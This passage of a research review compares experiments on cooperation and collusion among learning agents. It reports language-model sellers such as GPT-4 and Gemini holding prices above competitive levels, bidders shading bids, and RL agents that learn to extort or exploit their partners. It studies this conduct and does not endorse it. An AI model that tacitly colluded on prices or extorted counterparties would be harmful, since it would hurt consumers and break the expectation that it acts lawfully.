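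Extortion works only against a partner that adapts, since one that always defects gives the extorter nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that agents designed to shape their partners' learning discovered extortion by themselves. Those partners adapted between games, by updating their weights. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that adapts within a game is open to the same treatment, and they tested the argument in three stages:

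1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise each strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training reinforced this until both were cooperating.

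In the third stage, each learner faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so it can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. This incentive exists even though two players who both stuck to the 80 per cent rule would soon stop cooperating and earn 0. In the full training pool, the fixed strategies force the learners to keep adapting, which keeps them responsive to the incentive.

The evidence for the third stage is also the weakest. With A2C, pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. The A2C agent from the second stage had also behaved irregularly. It earned about 1.25 against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the other method, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had learned a complex way to exploit that partner. A2C agents still cooperated in the full pool, where, partway through training, agents of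 both kinds tried to extort each other early in a game and then cooperated more, as the explanation predicts.

### Is a varied pool cooperative design?

There is a good case that training against a pool of random strategies does not amount to designing agents to cooperate. Each agent receives only its own reward, and A2C does not use the partner's payoff or model how the partner learns. The random strategies also don't teach agents to be cooperative, because most of them give little reason to cooperate. If the strategies responded only to the agent's last move, with two random probabilities, cooperating would earn more than defecting against only one in eight of them. The learners did defect heavily against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. On this view, the pool is a feature of the environment, like the amount of food in Gathering.

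However, Weis and colleagues chose the pool because they expected it to produce cooperation. Earlier work with learning-aware agents had found that mixed populations were important, and the pool was meant to recreate that effect with simpler agents. They also hid the partners' identities, and cooperation collapsed when they did not.

Choosing a learner's partner can be a way of designing for cooperation. Morri and colleagues used their reciprocity method to train an agent to cooperate, then froze it and used it as a teacher for independent learners. These learners had no cooperative design of their own and would otherwise have failed to cooperate.

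The pool of random strategies counts as cooperative design in this experiment because it was built in to produce cooperation. But it is much less specific than a teacher. A developer might train agents against varied partners just to make them robust, and could get cooperation without intending it.

### Language models that set prices

Language models that can adapt in context don't automatically cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2b, with separate PPO updates in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each saw only the previous round's moves, and both learned to defect. When one agent instead updated only after its partner had learned over five successive games, it learned to exploit the partner.

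The language models in the best-known pricing experiments receive no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. In each of 300 periods, each agent received instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through prices.

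The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first version repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92. With the second version they averaged 1.69, a collusion index of about 0.48.

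When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials, so the reminder about undercutting does not seem to have worked by adding information. Q-learners had colluded less when they knew that demand falls as price rises, but these agents already knew this and charged the most.

The result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2, when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, which gives an index of about 0.70, and the average profit gain was 43 per cent.

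### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced prices, though each replacement also erased the agent's other notes.

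There is less evidence that the agents would punish a price cut severely enough to deter it. With the first version of the instructions, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next, holding the agent's own previous price constant. With the second version, it was only about 0.002 lower. By the first estimate, if a rival permanently cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62, the agent's price would eventually fall by about 0.03. Under the duopoly's demand formula, the rival would then earn about 0.34 per period instead of 0.32, so it would still gain from the cut.

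The agents might respond more strongly to a large price cut than this average suggests. But these results fit sellers that expect a price war better than sellers that would start one. High prices could then last because no seller cuts its price to see whether a war follows, as with the Q-learners that never tried a profitable deviation.

Patience had less effect in Fish and colleagues' experiment than it did among Q-learners. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, from 1.689 to 1.685, though the instruction didn't say how strong the preference should be. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 different time horizons. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10 per cent more, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the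 competitive price.

What the agents see and how they set prices also matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a market where the cheapest seller serves everyone. Agents that saw a full record, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every period could sustain high prices against copies of themselves. Other agents received summaries, updated every 25 or 50 periods, and chose probabilities for a list of prices. They moved towards the competitive price, as PPO did in the same market. The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

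### Bids that depend on the wording

Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in 300 first-price auctions for an item that both valued equally. In March 2024, they ran this experiment 12 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average. When the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6 per cent. The seller therefore received about 77 per cent of the value in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. The memoryless Q-learning bidders discussed earlier paid only 24 per cent of the value.

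After each auction, the agents learned the minimum bid that would have won. The same information had made Q-learners bid almost competitively, but GPT-4 still bid low. This may be because GPT-4 could see the last 100 auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz had warned that bidders with memory might use the information to collude. The instructions may be a simpler explanation, since they drew the agents' attention to the benefit of bidding low.

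### Markets with different language models

Competing firms may well use different models. Lee tested this case in September 2026, using the same demand formula with four sellers. The sellers were cheap models with reasoning set to the minimum, drawn from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table covers the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

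| Sellers | Average profit gain, per cent | Average price | Settled runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35 | 2.06 | 1 |
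| Two Claude, two GPT | −4 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost most of their customers, so their negative profit gain does not mean that they competed. Four of the all-Gemini runs had the same problem, with prices stuck at 3.00.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, but the difference was not significant. The market with one of each model had a lower profit gain than the single-model markets on average, but only one of two tests remained significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that groups of sellers using different models were not always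 less prone to collusion than groups using one.

Gemini sellers tended to keep the market price high, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers earned more than the Gemini sellers they were paired with, and only GPT sellers earned less. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Gemini's profit gain was 59 per cent and DeepSeek's was 87 per cent. Across all markets after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in only 22 per cent of the periods that followed a new undercut by a rival, and Claude sellers did so in 18 per cent.

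Small undercuts were therefore profitable and mostly went unpunished, which is evidence against tacit collusion in the strict sense. A larger undercut could have been far more profitable. If three sellers charged the monopoly price, the fourth could raise its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. An undercut that large might have provoked a stronger response, but Lee measured only those that happened in ordinary play.

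### Independent in a weaker sense

The language models in these markets are independent learners only in a loose sense. Their weights don't change, so they adapt only through the price record and, in most cases, notes they write to themselves. They also start with a great deal of relevant knowledge. Keppo and colleagues note that the training data include textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly, so before it sets its first price, a model may have been trained on text saying that price wars hurt profits. Fish and colleagues say that nobody can yet trace the agents' avoidance of price wars to particular training documents.

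Different companies train their models on overlapping text, including much of the public web, but they did not train them against each other in these markets, so anything the models have in common comes from before the experiment. Sellers using the same model share more, because they run on identical weights. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. Copies of a model can therefore start at the same high price without coordinating, much as identical bandits make the same moves. The four models still behaved differently from one another in their markets, despite their overlapping training data.

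The high prices are still a practical concern, because a firm could get them by telling a model only to maximise profit, but they are weaker evidence about what agents learn from each other. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate by training on their own rewards, whereas Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers opened above the monopoly price before they had seen any rival's price. Neither extortion nor punishment within the game can explain those opening prices.

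## What separates the cooperative cases from those that end in defection

The cases differ in so many ways at once that no single comparison explains them. The table sets them side by side.

| Case | Conflict of interest | What an agent sees of the other's last move | Actions | Cooperation is | Players | Exploration at the end of training | What sustains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
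| Gathering, plentiful food | None where apples regrow fastest | Only what is in view | 8 | A long policy | 2 | 10% | Attacking gains nothing |
| Gathering, scarce food | Yes | Only what is in view | 8 | A long policy | 2 | 10% | Agents attack |
| PPO in StarCraft | None | Only what is in view | Several | A long policy | Up to 27 | Random policy | Shared reward |
| PPO in Clean Up and Commons Harvest | Yes | Only what is in view | Several | A long policy | 5–7 | Random policy | Agents defect |
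| Small language models trained with PPO, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | The exact move | 2 | One action | 2 | Random policy | Agents defect |
| Q-learners with one-period memory, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | The exact move | 2 | One action | 2 | Constant | Usually Pavlov |
| Memoryless Q-learners, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Nothing | 2 | One action | 2 | Constant | Spontaneous coupling |
| Q-learning sellers | Yes | The exact price | 15 | One action | 2–4 | Close to zero | Disputed: punishment or untested deviations |
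| Q-learning bidders, first-price auction | Yes | Nothing | 19 | One action | 2 | Close to zero | Out-of-date estimates, and winners that lower their bids |
| Sequence models with varied partners | Yes | Every move so far | 2 | One action | 2 | Random policy | Probably mutual extortion |
| Language-model sellers | Yes | Recent prices | Any price | One action | 2–4 | No training in the market | Mostly earlier training |

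Only cases where the agents' interests conflict can show cooperation in a dilemma. In those cases, agents defect whenever cooperating takes a long sequence of actions, and cooperate in nearly every case where it takes a single action. The exception is the pair of small language models, which learned to defect even though they saw each other's moves. But the agents in the long-sequence cases also see only part of their surroundings, face more varied conditions and use different algorithms, so the pattern doesn't show which of these differences matters.

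### Seeing the rival's price

In the pricing duopoly, a seller observes only the last two prices, so it sees the exact size of a price cut in the next period. In Gathering, an agent sees an attack only while the attack's effects are in view.

Some experiments isolate this feature. When Deng and colleagues hid the rival's last price, tabular Q-learners fell close to the Nash price, while the deep learning sellers hardly changed. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, blurred the rival's price instead of hiding it. Their Q-learners compete in the same duopoly but change their prices at random moments. When one seller changes its price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q. They always move together at q = 1, as in the original experiment, and independently at q = 0.

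Some sellers saw their rival's current price, and others saw the rival's average price since they last changed their own. At q = 1, these two prices are the same. At q = 0, sellers that saw the current price still had a very high profit gain, while those that saw the average earned barely more than sellers pricing at random. An average can combine several different prices, so a seller can't tell a recent cut from an older one.

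Conjeaud and colleagues also forced price cuts and compared how trained and untrained sellers responded. Trained sellers that saw the current price showed a recognisable pattern of punishment and recovery, but those that saw the average price showed hardly any such pattern at low q. The researchers ran each setting only ten times, and the test does not establish that undercutting was unprofitable.

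Other results show that high prices don't always require both sellers to see each other's prices. Schlechtinger and coauthors report that deep reinforcement learning sellers charged supracompetitive prices without seeing each other's prices. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) paired a seller that remembered its rival's last price with one that remembered nothing, using Klein's market, in which sellers take turns. Over 1,000 runs, this pairing produced fixed prices more often and price cycles less often than a pairing of two sellers with memory.

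Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. But mutual punishment can't explain these fixed prices, because a seller with no memory can't respond to a price cut. Some strategies may still require memory. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), for example, impatient Q-learners cut prices in booms and raised them in downturns only if they could remember past prices.

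### Small markups and small temptations

Sellers can also cooperate partially by raising their prices slightly, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma must either cooperate or defect in each round. The following table, calculated from the duopoly's demand formula, shows how this affects the temptation to undercut. The last column gives the discount factor above which grim trigger can sustain the price.

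| Price both sellers charge | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Most a seller can gain by undercutting for one period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 43% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 1.78 | 87% | 10% | 0.24 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 100% | 22% | 0.39 |

Undercutting gains so little at 1.60 because profit is nearly flat around a seller's best price. A learner with noisy estimates could easily miss such a small gain.

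Cooperating only some of the time does not have this advantage in the standard prisoner's dilemma. If a player cooperates in one round out of ten, it loses an average of 0.1 per round and its partner gains 0.3, so the ratio of the player's loss to its partner's gain is still 1/3, as it is with full cooperation. Cleaning the river in Clean Up is probably closer to this, since an agent gives up time for every piece of waste it removes and shares the benefit with everyone.

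No experiment has isolated the effect of partial cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found lower prices on finer grids, but their sellers also had less training for each table entry. *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (2024) models public procurement auctions as a repeated variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Its learners struggled to coordinate tacitly unless the researchers built in cooperation. This fits the idea that a market loses its advantage for cooperation when firms face a plain prisoner's dilemma, but the study did not compare the same learners in a market with graded prices.

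### How soon an agent can respond

A seller can answer a price cut with one action in the next period, whereas an agent in Gathering has to find its attacker, turn towards it and hit it twice.

The delay matters little to a patient agent. With γ = 0.99, a punishment that starts ten steps later keeps 90 per cent of its deterrent value. Learning to punish is harder when it takes a sequence of actions. A seller exploring at random tries a given one of its 15 prices once in 15 attempts on average, while an agent choosing at random among eight actions performs a given sequence of five once in 32,768. These figures exaggerate the difference if many sequences lead to a successful attack, but an agent that rarely punishes gives its rival little chance to learn from punishment.

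Conjeaud and colleagues isolate the timing of responses but not their length. When the sellers moved independently, a seller that had just been undercut might have to wait while the rival changed its own price again. This did little harm to collusion if the sellers saw current prices. But sellers with no memory hardly ever kept prices above the competitive level.

Spontaneous coupling produces cooperation only if both sellers give up a low price at about the same time. To check this, the researchers let two sellers with two available prices move together for 100,000 updates and then made them move independently. The sellers alternated between high and low prices before the switch and mostly charged the low price afterwards.

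Western Australia requires all petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues argue that such rules increase the risk of algorithmic collusion, especially if firms can easily see their rivals' prices.

None of these experiments made a punishment take more steps while leaving everything else unchanged. An experimenter could do this by requiring a seller to choose the same low price several times before it took effect.

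### Adding memory to deep learners

The networks in Gathering had no memory. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) tested the effect of adding memory to similar learners in a financial market.

Two traders each have 100 shares to sell over ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each trader wants to sell before the other does. Each trader's cost is how much less it receives than if it had sold everything at the starting price of 10. By the paper's formulas, the best joint outcome is for both to sell ten shares per period, at a cost of 13.0 each. In the Nash benchmark, each sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last, at a cost of 13.7.

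The traders were independent deep Q-networks. The researchers trained ten pairs for each version of the network and tested each pair over 500 episodes. They also tracked how often both traders beat the Nash benchmark during training. If outcomes varied at random around the benchmark, both would beat it in about 25 per cent of episodes.

| What the traders could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Current price, own remaining shares and time | Close to the Nash benchmark; both traders usually beat it in 25 per cent of episodes or fewer |
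| The same, with a network that gave more weight to the price | Mostly close to the Nash benchmark |
| The same, plus past prices and the trader's own past sales | Both traders beat the Nash benchmark in many runs, and often in well over 25 per cent of episodes |

Without memory, a trader could work out its rival's total sales from the price and its own remaining shares, but not their timing. With a record of past prices and its own past sales, it could work out each of the rival's moves. Traders with this information sold more slowly than in the Nash benchmark but faster than in the best joint outcome. They did not fully reach either outcome even when trained for up to 60,000 episodes instead of 10,000.

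This is the most direct evidence that memory matters to deep learners, but the network with memory also had a different structure, using a transformer to process the past. The researchers also did not force one trader to sell faster to test whether the other would punish it, so the slower selling may not depend on punishment.

Some of the apparent cooperation could also be ordinary competition under a different reward. According to the formula in the paper, the training reward included an extra penalty for large sales that the Nash benchmark leaves out. If both traders committed to their schedules in advance and took this penalty into account, each would pay about 13.3 in equilibrium, roughly halfway between the two benchmarks. The penalty wouldn't explain why traders without memory stayed near the Nash benchmark, unless memory just helped the others learn better.

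Memory alone is not enough to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues' sequence models had access to the entire game and still defected when they trained only against each other.

### More opponents, and more information about them

Gridworld dilemmas often have five or more players, while pricing experiments usually have two. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied how the pattern of contacts between agents affects cooperation. They placed 32 independent deep Q-learners on a network, where each played the prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen neighbours. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 0.1 and raised its opponent's by 0.5. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous move, which the opponent had often made against a different agent.

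In random networks where each pair had more than a 20 per cent chance of being connected, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. The researchers suggest that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to meet the same kind of opponent twice in a row. An agent that defects may also have moved on before anyone punishes it.

Son and colleagues also changed who was connected to whom while keeping the average number of neighbours fixed. When agents were more than 3.5 links apart on average, mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent. When they were fewer than 3 links apart on average, it rose above 90 per cent in some runs. Son and colleagues think defection spreads faster through networks with shorter paths, but the experiment did not track how it spreads.

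In another experiment, agents learned to choose their opponents from the whole population. This let cooperators seek each other out, so the setup was close to being designed for cooperation. The researchers varied how many past actions agents could see and whether they could identify each opponent, and ran each combination 20 times.

| Past actions visible | Opponent's identity hidden | Opponent's identity visible |
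|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual cooperation became common | Below 30% mutual cooperation |
| 5 or 10 | No significant difference from seeing 1 | Above 50% mutual cooperation |

In one case, giving agents more information about their opponents reduced cooperation. Son and colleagues explain that a defector can learn to exploit one identifiable victim, while a cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. With a longer record of actions, agents can judge opponents by their behavior and apply what they learn from one to others.

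In a duopoly, a seller always knows who cut the price, and its response always affects that rival. In Clean Up or Harvest, an agent may need to identify the defector and punish it without hurting the others. Son and colleagues leave such games to future work, so their results only suggest that this difficulty contributes to the failures in Clean Up and Harvest.

### Exploration that fades or continues

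Agents in the main duopoly experiment had nearly stopped exploring by the end, but those in Gathering continued to explore. Chica and colleagues proved that high prices can last without punishment once exploration stops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which Q-learning sellers that kept exploring enough did not collude.

But continued exploration does not always end cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer held exploration and learning rates constant for Q-learners with one-period memory and measured how much time they spent cooperating. They reasoned that a learner abandons an equilibrium when random events reverse the order of its estimates for two actions. This is most likely in the state where the two estimates are closest, so the equilibrium whose smallest gap between estimates is larger should last longer.

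In the standard prisoner's dilemma without exploration, the smallest gap is 2γ − 1 for Pavlov, where γ is the discount factor, and 1 for permanent defection. Pavlov's gap would be larger only if γ were above 1, which is impossible, so defection should dominate. Milder dilemmas can favour cooperation. With T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and an exploration rate of 10 per cent, the formula predicts mostly cooperation for γ above 0.31 if R is 0.9, but mostly defection at every γ if R is 0.6.

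The researchers tested this rule on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The rule's accuracy score was between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5. Cooperation can therefore survive constant exploration, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. Grim trigger almost never appeared, as expected given its poor recovery from mistakes.

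Exploration can both lower prices and delay their fall. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that sellers without memory eventually reach the Nash price. Prices fall when one seller explores and undercuts while the other keeps losing money at the high price. When both explore, the estimated value of the high price repeatedly recovers, which delays the fall.

In a gridworld, constant exploration may do more harm because cooperation takes many steps. An agent that chooses at random among eight actions in 10 per cent of steps completes a particular 20-step sequence without a wrong step only 16 per cent of the time. But a wrong step often does little damage. None of the gridworld experiments described above tested the effect by gradually reducing exploration to zero while keeping everything else the same.

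### Different learners and different yardsticks

Some of the contrast between pricing games and gridworlds may come from the algorithms researchers use. Gridworld experiments mostly use deep Q-networks or PPO, while the best-known pricing results come from tabular Q-learning. When Deng and colleagues put all three in the same logit duopoly, only the tabular learners charged much more than the Nash price. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which the same algorithm can produce high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection when only its learning rate and discount factor change.

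Training lengths are also hard to compare. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering for 40 million steps, far more than the million or so periods a Q-learning seller needs. But one exchange of attacks can take dozens of steps, while each pricing period is a complete round of the game. The effect of longer training also varies by game. It led to more attacks in Harvest but more Pavlov play among Q-learners with one-period memory.

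The two literatures also measure success differently. Pricing studies usually use the competitive outcome as their baseline, so any price above it looks like collusion. Bichler and colleagues explicitly call any supracompetitive price "algorithmic collusion", whatever sustains it. Gridworld studies usually compare the agents' combined return with the best joint return, and any shortfall looks like a failure to cooperate. The table applies both measures to results from earlier sections.

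| Outcome | Share of the possible gain over the competitive outcome | Share of the best joint return |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learning sellers | 85% | 95% |
| Two PPO agents in the Traveler's Dilemma | 63% | 70% |
| Two sellers at the Nash price | 0% | 66% |
| Mutual defection in the standard prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 33% |

Measured by profit gain, as in the pricing studies, the PPO agents in the Traveler's Dilemma did about as well as three Q-learning sellers, which had a gain of 64 per cent. That result would probably count as collusion in a pricing study, but it looks like a partial failure when Morri and colleagues compare it with the optimum. Measured by share of the best joint return, as in the gridworld studies, sellers that compete fully get 66 per cent. Selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma Arena did slightly worse, reaching 63 per cent of the return of agents with a common reward.

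The competitive benchmark can be misleading. Koulouris and Campajola also trained traders that had to fix their selling schedules in advance, so neither could respond to the other. In one version of the market, both did better than the Nash benchmark. But their schedules almost exactly matched the Nash schedule for a second version, in which each trader's sales had a larger immediate effect on the other's price. The researchers think this happened because the traders had too little information to tell the two versions apart, not because they had learned to cooperate.

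Averages can also hide differences between pairs of sellers. Siegieda notes that an average price of 0.42 could come from some pairs that hold the monopoly price of 0.5 and others whose prices keep cycling. Random exploration can raise the average too. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, memoryless sellers' profit gain fell as they explored more, then rose again because sellers choosing at random often picked high prices.

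Researchers could reduce these problems by training the same learners in a pricing game and a gridworld dilemma and reporting both measures in each game. They would still need a competitive benchmark for the gridworld, and the equilibrium of a gridworld game is usually too complex to calculate. The returns of trained defectors are a practical substitute, but they depend on how well those agents learned to defect.

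A common measure of cooperation would mainly change how intermediate results are classified. The clearest gridworld failures would still count as failures. In Clean Up, for example, Guo and colleagues' agents earned nothing when they were rewarded individually.
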